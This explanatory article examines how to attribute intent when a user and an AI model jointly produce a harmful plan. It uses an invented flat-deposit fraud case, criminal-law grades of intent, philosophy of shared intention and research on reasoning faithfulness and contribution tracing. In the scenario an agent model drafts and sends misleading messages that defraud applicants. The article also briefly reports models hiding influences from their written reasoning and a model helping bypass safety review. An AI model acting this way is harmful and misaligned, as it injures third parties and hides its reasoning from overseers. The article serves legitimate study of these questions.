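# Attributing intent when a person and an AI model make a harmful plan together

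## What is the problem of attributing intent in a joint plan?

A joint plan is one whose content came partly from a user and partly from an AI model, over one or more exchanges. Attributing intent means working out what the people behind the plan were trying to do, or what they knew. This matters because most criminal offences require a particular state of mind, as explained in *AI and the Law* (2025) by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales. A plan that one person wrote alone is fair evidence of what that person meant, but a joint plan is weaker evidence because the model may have written the most damaging line, and the user may have studied it, skimmed it or never read it.

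### The flat-deposit example

In an invented case, a user asks a model how to raise money from an empty flat. The model drafts an advertisement for a tenant and suggests taking a deposit. The user asks whether several applicants could each pay a deposit. The model writes a schedule for collecting five deposits of £800 on the same flat, and a message to keep the applicants waiting, which tells each of them that the flat is theirs once some checks go through. The user replies "use it". The model is running as an agent, which means it can act through other software as well as write, and it sends the messages. At most one applicant can move in, so at least £3,200 of the £4,000 comes from people who will get nothing for it.

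Two explanations fit this transcript. In one, the user meant to cheat applicants before opening the chat. They kept the first request vague because the model might have refused a blunt one, and they asked about several applicants to steer it towards the scheme. In the other, the user wanted a tenant and had not thought of deposits until the model mentioned them. They asked about several applicants out of curiosity, and the model replied with a tidy schedule that made the practice look ordinary.

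Both histories produce the same finished plan, with the same advertisement, five rows and message. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) argues that finished work in general reveals little about how the judgments behind it emerged. A person may write every sentence while the system supplies the central idea, or the system may write nearly everything to a plan the person already had. The trace, which is the record of prompts, replies, edits and actions, can show who contributed what, and researchers have methods for measuring such contributions. In the case of the flat deposits, it shows that the user introduced the several applicants and the model introduced the reassuring message. But both histories leave the same trace, down to the last word the user typed. Anything that distinguishes them lies outside the trace and might be found, for example, in an earlier web search or in what the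 user did with the money.

The second history also leaves the user's intent open. The user who drifted may still have intended the fraud by the time they typed "use it". They may have read the message, seen that it would mislead at least four people, and gone ahead for the cash. Or they may not have understood what they were approving.

### Four questions about one plan

Someone who asks whose plan it was may want to know who caused its content, who wrote it, who intended the harm, or who should be held responsible for it. These questions have different answers in the flat example, though people often conflate them.

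Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test for causation, under which a person's conduct is a cause if the result would not have happened without it. Both parties caused the schedule by this test, since it would not exist if either the user's question or the model's reply were missing. For the fraud, the result depends on the user's history. A user who had planned it would probably have collected several deposits even without help, while a user who drifted into it might never have thought of it. The same suggestion from the model could therefore be decisive for the user who drifted but incidental for the one who had planned the fraud.

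It is easier to establish who wrote a plan than who intended the harm, but the first doesn't settle the second. The model wrote the advertisement, the schedule and the message, while the user wrote a few short lines. The user may still have intended the harm, just as a politician who knowingly reads out a speechwriter's lie has still lied.

Few parties could have intended the harm. Nobody at the companies behind the model had heard of the flat. Philosophers dispute whether a model can intend anything, but according to the Law Commission, the question under present criminal law is whether the relevant *person* had the required knowledge, not whether the AI system did. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can prosecute it. That leaves the user, and the two histories differ on the user's state of mind.

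Who should answer for the plan depends on norms as well as facts. A user who honestly misread the schedule intended no harm but should still return the money. Ye similarly argues that traces can reveal how AI shaped a judgment but cannot determine who is responsible when that judgment causes damage, because responsibility depends on the obligations of the setting.

There is some evidence that ordinary people treat these questions separately. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave people in Britain and the United States a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. In one version the user orders the hacking, while in another the user asks only for money and the system chooses the means. Participants scored each party from 0 to 100 on causality, blame and foreseeability, and judged how likely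 the loss would have been without that party.

| Mean score | User ordered the hacking: user / AI | User asked only for money: user / AI |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | 82 / 62 | 51 / 80 |
| Blame | 87 / 47 | 50 / 74 |
| Foreseeability | 81 / 52 | 42 / 69 |

When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without either party, yet they blamed the user far more. So they mostly blamed whichever party had chosen the illegal means, rather than basing blame directly on how necessary each party was to the loss. The flat example falls between the two versions, because the user raised the idea of several applicants and the model turned it into a scheme. It is also harder to judge because Carro and Lagnado told their participants who had contributed what, whereas an investigator with the flat transcript has to work out why the user asked the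 question.

### Grades of intent

Most crimes require both an *actus reus*, the wrongful act or failure to act, and a *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that must go with it. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on crimes involving generative AI, starts from the same division. In the flat example, the user just types "use it", and the messages go out. That act is the same in both histories, so any difference in guilt has to come from the mens rea.

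The law grades that state of mind. The best-known scale is in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for state legislatures. It has four grades, applied here to the result that applicants lose their money:

| Grade | Test | The user on typing "use it" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Wants applicants to lose their deposits |
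| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only to clear a debt, but is sure that at least four applicants will never see their money again |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Hopes to repay applicants out of next month's wages, and realises that the wages may not stretch |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not | Skims the schedule and takes its five rows for five viewings |

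Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. The difference is that a reckless user is aware of the risk and a negligent user isn't. Proving a higher grade also satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute names no grade, the minimum is recklessness.

The *Model Penal Code* applies the grades to each element of a crime, not to a plan as a whole. The same user might want the money (purpose), be almost sure that each applicant thinks the flat is theirs (knowledge), and take a chance on whether anyone loses out (recklessness). It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the user "had intent" without saying which element the question is about. The Code also treats someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless they actually believe that it does not. A user who avoids opening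 the message because they strongly suspect it is false would therefore still count as knowing that it is false.

These distinctions can determine whether someone has committed fraud under English law. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, knowing that it is or might be untrue or misleading, and intending by it to make a gain, cause a loss or expose someone to a risk of loss. A temporary gain is enough, so the user who hopes to repay everyone next month still intends a gain. It can be fraud even if no applicant pays. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Fraud Act 2006*, no gain or loss has to result, and it does not matter whether anyone believes the statement.

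The remaining elements are knowledge and dishonesty. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that they must prove the defendant actually knew a statement might be untrue, and that awareness of a risk that it might be untrue is not enough. That distinction is hard to apply to someone who half-read a message. For dishonesty, a jury first decides what the defendant actually knew or believed, then asks whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The user in the second history could therefore be guilty or innocent, depending on what they understood. A user who read and understood the message is in serious trouble even if they first saw the scheme thirty seconds earlier, just as they would be if they had planned it for a month. But a user who thought the schedule listed viewings lacks the required knowledge, however careless they were.

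Whether a user is guilty can also depend on timing. Under section 6 it is an offence to possess an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes data in electronic form. Prosecutors must show that the person intended someone to use it for fraud. On the face of it, then, a user who planned the fraud could already be committing this offence by having the saved schedule, before typing "use it", while a user who had not yet understood the scheme would not commit it by having the same file on their phone. Under the guidance, an offence may also be complete when a person fails to correct a false impression after circumstances change. A user who sees on Thursday what Monday's messages told the applicants, and lets them go on waiting, may become guilty then.

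### Evidence about the user, the model and the companies

Besides the user and the model, there is the *developer*, the company that trains the model, and the *deployer*, the company that offers it to users or builds it into a product. One company often does both, as when a developer runs its own chatbot.

To establish the user's intent, investigators have the typed words, the approvals and any evidence from outside the chat. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, considers intent notoriously hard to prove from loosely worded instructions, and proposes that civil courts look instead at what the log shows the user authorised. One of his cases comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs,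 and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Heyneman had set the goal, but the agent chose the means and didn't ask him before making the commitment. In the flat example, the model did propose the means to the user, who agreed. That two-word reply is strong evidence of approval but much weaker evidence of understanding. Approval may be enough for a civil court dividing up a loss, but a fraud prosecution must also prove understanding.

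For the model, investigators have its outputs and the actions it took. They can enter the same prompts again, but Just Security points out that models often respond differently to the same input, so a rerun shows at most a tendency. Yao does not think research into the inner workings of neural networks is ready for a court to rely on.

The companies made their choices before the conversation began. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes any AI output as combining layers of human intention: the developer chooses what the system optimises for and what data it learns from, the deployer chooses the audience, instructions and safeguards, and the user chooses the prompt. He compares a language model to a die with very many sides. Because the maker chose the odds but not the throw, their culpability depends on what they knew, or should have known, about the bad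 throws. This account helps locate the evidence about a developer, which would be in test results, warnings and the decision to release. It helps less with the two histories, because the user's prompts are the same in both.

Carro and Lagnado also included a developer in their hacking story. In one version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In another, it had never run the tests. Legally, the first looks like recklessness and the second like negligence at most, yet participants judged the two developers much alike. The user's instructions also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the developer's conduct, but it suggests that jurors may not find the legal grades of fault intuitive.

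A deployer's settings, such as whether its agent could message strangers without asking for confirmation, are also evidence, but they prove only a limited amount about what the deployer knew. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes and sends false statements to investors, with no employee checking them. The company knows that statements are going out but not what any particular one contains, so actual knowledge is hard to show. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. A company is also generally guilty only if the law can attribute to it the acts and state of mind of some human being, and nobody at the deployer read the message to the five applicants. The deployer's files might show that staff knew of rental scams in general, but that wouldn't show they knew about this flat, and accomplice law usually requires more than general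 awareness.

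## Can a model have intentions of its own?

A criminal court does not need to answer this question, because it cannot try a model, but an answer would help an investigator explain the flat-deposit plan. If the model was trying to get the applicants' money when it wrote the five-deposit schedule, then part of the scheme started with the model. But if it would have written a schedule for anything the user hinted at, the user's hint explains more of the scheme. The answer depends partly on what an intention is, which philosophers still dispute. It also depends on how the model behaves when circumstances change, and researchers can test that.

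### What it takes to have an aim

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett set a low bar for having beliefs and desires. People can predict what a thing will do from its physics or its design, but they can also treat it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and expecting it to act accordingly. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and he held that a system really does have beliefs and desires if the stance reliably predicts its behaviour across many situations. For example, few people could trace a chess program's code fast enough to foresee its next move, but anyone who assumes that it wants to win can guess that it will take an undefended queen.

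A chatbot passes this test easily. We would expect the schedule if the chatbot wanted to give the user a useful answer, but also if it wanted the user to get rich or the applicants to lose their money. To choose between these aims, Dennett would have to look at what the chatbot does in other conversations.

Accounts that require more usually rule out current models. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment (1980), a person who follows a rulebook for arranging Chinese characters could produce fluent replies without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. On this view, the model did not understand what a deposit was, so it could not have intended anyone to lose one. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) disagrees on a narrower point. It argues that imitating the steps of human reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning, because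 it can produce new information, and compares it to fast, intuitive thinking in people. If so, the model can reason, but that doesn't show that it understands what its conclusions mean for a tenant.

Other accounts of intention require consciousness. Coddington and Aryana (2024), in *Blurring the Line Between Human and Machine Minds*, argue that American law is built on such an account, because its concept of mens rea rests on the assumption that human beings are conscious and have free will. They consider conscious machines still theoretical, but they also think that language models undermine the legal assumption that human mental abilities are unique.

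Moral agency requires more than intention, because a moral agent must also be able to understand moral reasons and respond to them. A four-year-old who hides a sibling's toy intends to hide it, but nobody would prosecute the child. Someone can therefore accept that a model has aims while denying that it is a moral agent.

### Could the user and the model intend the plan together?

Even if a model has aims, it may not share an intention with the user. Michael Bratman, who developed his account of shared intention from the early 1990s, uses the example of two people painting a house. They share an intention if each intends that they paint it, and that they do so partly through the other's intention and through compatible plans, so they cannot be set on different colours. All of this must be common knowledge between them, and each must respond to what the other does.

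The conversation about the flat meets the conditions about coordination, since the model responds to every message and its schedule fits its advertisement. The other conditions are harder to meet. In the first history, the user hid the scheme's purpose, so the fraud was never out in the open, and even a human assistant typing the replies would not have shared an intention to commit it. In the second history, nobody hid anything, but a shared intention would still require the user to intend the plan to work through the model's own intention. Most people who type "use it" want the messages to go out and don't care whether the model intends that too. Bratman also treats intentions as commitments that persist and shape later planning. Any commitment the model has lasts only while the conversation is in its context, though an agent with long-term memory would come closer to meeting this condition.

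Margaret Gilbert holds that people intend something together when they are jointly committed to it, even if they don't each have a matching personal intention. They become jointly committed once each has openly expressed readiness to commit with the other. Neither can then call it off alone, and each has standing to rebuke the other for backing out. The user and the model have no such commitment, because the user can close the window at any time without owing the model an explanation, and the model has no standing to complain. This is so even though the model's offer of a schedule and the user's "use it" look a little like an exchange of commitments. On either account, then, the plan is joint in its content, but the user and the model did not intend it together.

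### The counterfactual test

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a more exact way to choose between possible aims. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will.

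The formal test has four steps:

1. Draw up a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each affects the others. Add the agent's beliefs, as probabilities, and its preferences, as utilities.
2. Take the action the agent chose, *a*, and list the alternatives to compare it with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this list the reference set.
3. Fix the suspected outcomes, *O*, at the values they would have had under *a*, whatever the agent does.
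4. Check whether some alternative, *a′*, is now at least as good for the agent as *a* was.

With EU standing for expected utility, the condition in the last step is:

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed as it would be under *a*)

The set *O* must also be minimal, meaning that fixing only some of its outcomes would not be enough. This rule covers people who have several reasons for acting. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. Testing one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. Once both deaths are fixed, he has no reason to plant the bomb, so he acted to bring about both.

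This shows which variables an agent was trying to affect, but not which result it intended. A surgeon whose patient dies was trying to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) therefore define the intended result as the best one the agent thought possible. Ward and colleagues found a flaw in this definition. Suppose a recommendation algorithm earns points whenever someone watches, and earns the most when a viewer falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm can't influence whether viewers fall asleep. Under the 2018 definition, it intends people to watch when they are asleep but not when they are awake. Ward and colleagues instead hold outcomes fixed separately in each circumstance, and prove that an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes its decision affects.

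The choice of alternatives to compare with the model's schedule also matters. Compared with refusing, the schedule has the obvious advantage of answering the user. A schedule for one deposit would also have answered the user, so comparing the two schedules isolates what the other four rows add. Those rows might bring in more money, or they might simply match the user's question about several applicants.

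Real systems do not come with a list of beliefs and utilities. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version: change the situation so that the outcome no longer depends on the action, and see whether the agent behaves differently. For the flat, an investigator could rerun the conversation with changes like these:

| Possible aim | Change to the conversation | Evidence for that aim |
|---|---|---|
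| Answering the user | The user already has a schedule for several deposits | The model does something other than write one |
| Raising money for the user | The user has just received £4,000 from a relative | The model drops back to one deposit |
| Making applicants lose money | The property has five rooms to let, so each deposit secures a room | The model stops offering the schedule |

The first two changes guarantee the outcome anyway, and the last prevents it. The flat is invented, so there are no results to report, but a model would probably still write the schedule for five rooms. If so, the applicants' loss was not its reason for writing it. This would reflect less well on the model than it sounds, because a model that gives the same answer for one flat and for five rooms gives the loss no weight.

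The wording of a change to the prompt can make the test misleading. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped helping once the user claimed to have that knowledge. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, or the name may have shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. A prompt stating that the applicants would lose their money anyway could easily trigger a refusal in the same way. Changing the number of rooms is safer because it does not mention harm.

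Even a clear result depends on how the analyst describes the outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley into one man, whose body stops it before it hits five others. The person at the lever intended only the hit if the causal model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, but intended the death if one variable covers both. In the flat case, the applicants' loss is a side effect if the analyst treats it and the user's gain as two effects of collecting deposits, but an intended means if the analyst treats them as a single transfer of money.

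The test also covers only direct intent, which is close to what the *Model Penal Code* calls purpose. Bob knew that Alice's car would burn, and the law could hold that knowledge against him. A model that passed the test could also have had the information that four applicants would lose out, so its knowledge needs separate evidence.

Such tests are now cheap to run on real conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and samples new replies, for roughly one or two dollars per investigation. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 in 30, which suggests that the names had caused the error. One edited prompt is rarely conclusive, though. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025)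 describes a related test for autonomous agents that scores how far an agent's behaviour points to an intention and how much agency it had. If the scores are inconclusive, the method generates more counterfactual scenarios and averages the results, but there may still be too little evidence either way.

### Do models know why they act?

It would be quicker to ask the model why it wrote the schedule, or to read the reasoning that many models write before answering. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. To test this, they usually plant a hint in a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and check whether the model changes its answer to match. If it does, the hint influenced the answer, and faithful reasoning should mention it.

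In 2025 Anthropic gave planted hints to its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and to DeepSeek-R1, and found that the models often left the hints out of their written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports acknowledgment rates as low as 25% for some hints. Planted hints are artificial, but Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, also found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions, though it was rare. They concluded that written reasoning is better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones.

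*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the private reasoning mentioned the hint but the visible answer did not, and in 11.8% neither did. *Lie to Me* (2026) found an extreme case in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. These percentages depend on how faithfulness is judged. Two automatic methods in the same study gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. Still, the visible reply about the flat would be poor evidence of what prompted it, and the hidden reasoning would be better evidence if someone had kept it.

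Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanations help anyone predict what it will do next. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Other models saw the answer to the first question and predicted the answer to the second, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

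(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the score is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations contained real information. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, and the average score on moral dilemmas was 6%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A model's explanation may also be unreliable in the flat case, where the investigator wants to understand a harmful choice.

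A model might explain itself well because it has some access to its own workings, or because it is good at guessing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes in its overview that the evidence is mixed. Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of special access.

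Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested a model's claims about what it intended. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a reply by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the model called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a pattern of internal activity representing bread at a point before the word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The claim therefore depended on the model's earlier internal state and not only on the text. But it was false, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

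In a separate test, Lindsey told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the thought about 20% of the time at the best settings, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suspected that models were only noticing something odd. They added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a topic, without altering its internal activity. The open-weight models they tested often reported an injection in these trials too, and could not reliably tell the two apart when offered both as answers. They could not test Claude this way because the version Lindsey used was not available outside Anthropic. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) has since identified internal components that affect whether a model reports an interference.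 That is good evidence of a causal link, but reporting an artificial disturbance is very different from a model explaining why it wrote a schedule.

Training may help. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for the features of each option, then asked them what weights they were using. The answers correlated with the real weights at about 0.5, and further training raised their accuracy to roughly the human level. Outsiders have less evidence about the newest commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and that Anthropic and OpenAI evaluate and report faithfulness differently.

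### Aims without blame

A model can therefore have aims in a functional sense, because its behaviour tends towards certain results and changes when those results no longer depend on it. A model could pass the tests without being conscious or understanding that fraud is wrong, so they cannot show that it deserves blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness as how much more likely an action made the harm than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome. Suppose the fraud had a 90% chance of going ahead after the model provided the schedule, and that giving a warning instead would have been no burden. If the warning would have cut the chance to 30% for the user who drifted into the fraud, providing the schedule scores 0.6. If the user who had planned the fraud would still have gone ahead 85% of the time, it scores 0.05. The formula would give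 the same figures for a person or a program, so it does not settle whether it makes sense to blame either.

Some scholars propose a functional equivalent of the guilty mind for AI. Under present law, though, a finding about a model's aims is mainly useful as evidence about people. In one of their selected examples, Karvonen and colleagues found that a model helped an employee secretly bypass safety review and legal oversight because of an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". An investigator can question whoever wrote that instruction, though that person may not have expected such a result. In the flat case, if the schedule disappeared when the investigator deleted the user's question about several applicants, the investigator would focus on why the user asked it. If the model proposed five deposits to anyone with an empty flat, the developer would have more to explain.

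## Can a transcript show who shaped the plan?

Rerunning the flat conversation with small changes would show what the model tends to propose. The original transcript is evidence of which ideas each party put into this particular plan. Anyone can read a five-turn exchange closely, but real conversations can run to dozens of turns, and a party can shape a plan with a hint as well as an instruction. Researchers have therefore tried to measure each party's contribution automatically.

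### Why detecting AI text is not enough

An AI-text detector estimates whether a model produced a passage. A good one would flag the message to the five applicants, but nobody disputes that the model wrote it. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (Chang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label "AI-generated" covers everything from a person's own text polished by a model to text that a model produced almost alone. A user who invented the scheme and only wanted better English could therefore get the same result as a user who had never thought of it. A detector might also miss the model's role if the user had retyped its scheme in their own words.

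Ye describes how ICML, a machine-learning conference, barred some of its reviewers from using language models in 2026 and used hidden prompts to catch those who did. It then rejected hundreds of submissions over reviews that appeared to break the rule. Ye objects that detecting a model's involvement reveals little about which parts of a review the reviewer delegated, or whether they could defend the review.

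Chang and colleagues propose a watermark that records the AI's role. The system first classifies the request as assistive (edit this text) or creative (write something from this idea). While generating the answer, it slightly favours a random half of its vocabulary, using a different half for each role. Someone who has both lists can later count how many words in the text come from each and calculate how likely those counts would be by chance. The method requires the model's operator to cooperate, and they tested it only on two small models. It would also be of little use to an investigator in the case of the flat, because the schedule would probably carry the creative mark whether the user had hinted at several deposits or spelled out the whole fraud. To find that difference, the investigator would need to examine the conversation.

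### How CoTrace works

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a method for analysing the conversation. CoTrace represents a goal as an outcome plus a set of requirements, written *g* = (*o*, *R*). The outcome is what the parties are trying to produce, such as a plan for raising money from the flat. A requirement is the smallest condition that can be checked separately with a yes or no, such as "several applicants each pay a deposit". Requirements are small enough to trace back to particular lines of the conversation.

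The method has four stages, and language models do most of the reading:

1. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini splits each message into actions, which are the smallest things a speaker does in it, such as asking, suggesting or drafting. Each action has one role. A shaper action proposes a goal, idea or constraint, an executor action carries one out, and "other" covers the rest.
2. GPT-5.2 lists the outcomes and requirements, and records which actions created, revised or deleted each requirement.
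3. A filter keeps the earlier turns whose content is similar enough to the turn where the requirement originated. GPT-5.2 then decides whether each action in them made a direct contribution, had an indirect influence or had no connection, and scores its strength.
4. The program adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

A party contributes directly by stating or changing a requirement, and influences the plan indirectly by saying or producing something that leads the other party to state one. For example, a draft with a gap may prompt the user to ask for what is missing.

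The formula for the last stage is:

*M*(*p*, *ρ*, *r*) = Σ 1[role(*a*) = *ρ*] × *I*(*a* → *r*), summed over every action *a* in *A*ₚ

- *M* is the contribution score.
- *p* is the speaker, either the user or the model.
- *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) is the role, either shaper or executor.
- *r* is the requirement.
- *A*ₚ is the set of all actions by speaker *p*, and *a* is one of them.
- 1[role(*a*) = *ρ*] equals 1 if the action has that role and 0 if it does not, so the sum skips actions with other roles.
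- *I*(*a* → *r*) is the action's influence on the requirement, from 1 to 5, or 0 if there is no connection.

Adding *M* over all the requirements gives each party's total for the plan.

Kim and colleagues count only goals that someone states in the conversation and deliberately avoid inferring hidden intentions. CoTrace therefore gives both histories of the flat the same score.

### The flat deposits, scored by hand

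One requirement of the plan is that several applicants each pay a deposit for the same flat. Kim and colleagues give 5 points to each action in the turn where a requirement originates, 4 or 5 to other direct contributions, and 1 to 3 to indirect influence. The scores below are illustrative and fall within those ranges. The user's question about several applicants is the difficult one to score.

| Action | If the question is a direct contribution | If the question is indirect influence |
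|---|---|---|
| User asks how to raise money from the flat | 1 (shaper) | 1 (shaper) |
| Model suggests taking a deposit | 2 (shaper) | 2 (shaper) |
| User asks whether several applicants could each pay | 5 (shaper) | 3 (shaper) |
| Model writes the five-deposit schedule | 5 (executor) | 5 (shaper) |
| *M*(user, shaper, *r*) | 6 | 4 |
| *M*(model, shaper, *r*) | 2 | 7 |
| User's share of the shaping | 75% | 36% |

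If the user's question was a direct contribution, the user created the requirement and the model only carried it out. If the question was an indirect influence, the model created the requirement by writing the schedule, and the user's share falls by more than half.

The instructions that Kim and colleagues gave the judging model support both readings. They list asking for a requirement as a direct contribution, but they also state that tentative words such as "could" and "maybe" do not create a requirement. The user asked only whether several applicants *could* pay. A judge might combine the rules, scoring the question as a direct request worth 4 points while treating the schedule as the origin. The user would have 5 points out of 12, or 42%.

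How to score "use it" is also unclear. If the schedule had already created the requirement, those words neither propose anything nor carry anything out, so they would probably count as "other" and earn no points. But a strict judge might decide that nothing was binding until the user approved it, which would make "use it" the origin of the requirement and give the user 5 points. A prosecutor would probably care more about those two words than about anything else the user typed, but CoTrace might give them no points.

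Adding up scores across the whole plan also gives the lie no special weight. Suppose there is a second requirement, that each applicant hears that the flat is theirs. The model's message scores 5 for creating it, and the user's question about several applicants scores 2 for prompting it. Across both requirements, the user's share is 53% (8 points out of 15) if the question directly created the first requirement, and 33% (6 out of 18) if it did not. These totals would change just as much if the model had instead insisted on a photograph of the kitchen. The lie might not be counted at all, because Kim and colleagues tell the judge not to treat the mere content of a draft as a requirement.

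### Who shapes goals in real conversations?

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 English conversations with commercial chatbots, all about programming, data analysis, writing or planning. Depending on the task, the models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping and 96–99% of the execution. They rarely set the overall objective, but their share rose as goals became more specific and was largest for individual requirements. Many of these requirements were technical details that users seldom mention. In data analysis, the models eventually created more requirements than the users did.

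The flat conversation follows this pattern, since the user wanted money and the model supplied the number of deposits, the amount and the message. Raising money from an empty flat is an innocent objective, but the fraud is in the details the model wrote. A low overall percentage for the model could therefore be misleading in a harmful case.

Models often had some influence on the requirements that users created. Kim and colleagues sorted 30 of these by hand and found that 18 followed something the model had produced, such as a draft that the user then wanted to change. Among 30 requirements that models had created, 14 came from the user's broad goal or unstated preference, and 11 from a question or request that left the details open. The user's question about several applicants could show influence in either direction, because it followed the model's suggestion of a deposit and left the model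 to work out the details.

Kim and colleagues also compared three of the tasks with logs of people working with autonomous agents. The agents created a much smaller share of the requirements:

| Task | Models' share in chat | Models' share as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The two sets of logs involved different users and models, which might explain the difference. To isolate the effect of the setting, Kim and colleagues ran 288 simulations in which AI models played both the user and the assistant. In the chat version, the assistant had to send a message before each use of a tool, while in the agent version it could act without sending one. The assistant created 43% of the requirements in the chat version and 25% in the agent version.

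They conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. A less reassuring explanation for part of the gap may be that an agent can make a choice without stating it as a requirement. The agent that signed Sebastian Heyneman up for a sponsorship in Davos shaped his plans considerably through its actions. CoTrace could miss a choice like that because it excludes methods of implementation and one-off decisions from the requirements. An investigator would need the record of an agent's actions as well as the chat.

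People may not notice how much a model has decided for them. Ten participants planned a day trip for their parents with a chatbot, rated each party's contribution from 1 to 5, and then rated it again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Nine said the tool had helped them notice something new. One participant agreed with the chatbot's final plan but "didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

Participants changed their ratings of execution the most, lowering their own contribution by 1.8 points on average and raising the chatbot's by 0.5. For goal-shaping, individual ratings moved in both directions and the averages barely changed, rising by 0.2 for the participants and falling by 0.4 for the chatbot. So the study is better evidence that people overestimate how much of the work they did than that they misjudge whose ideas they were following. The study was very small, and Kim and colleagues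 acknowledge that participants may have anchored on the scores they saw.

### How reliable are the scores?

One of the researchers checked samples from 37 conversations by hand and found that 96.6% of the goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels were correct. These figures cover only what CoTrace extracted, not what it missed. On average, participants in the travel study rated their agreement with each part of the analysis higher than 4 out of 5.

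The errors matter more than the averages in a case like the flat. Six of the nine incorrect influence labels named the wrong party. In some of these, the user had stated a broad goal and the model had worked out the concrete requirements, but the judge named the user as the one who mainly shaped the plan. A judge could easily make the same mistake with the flat conversation.

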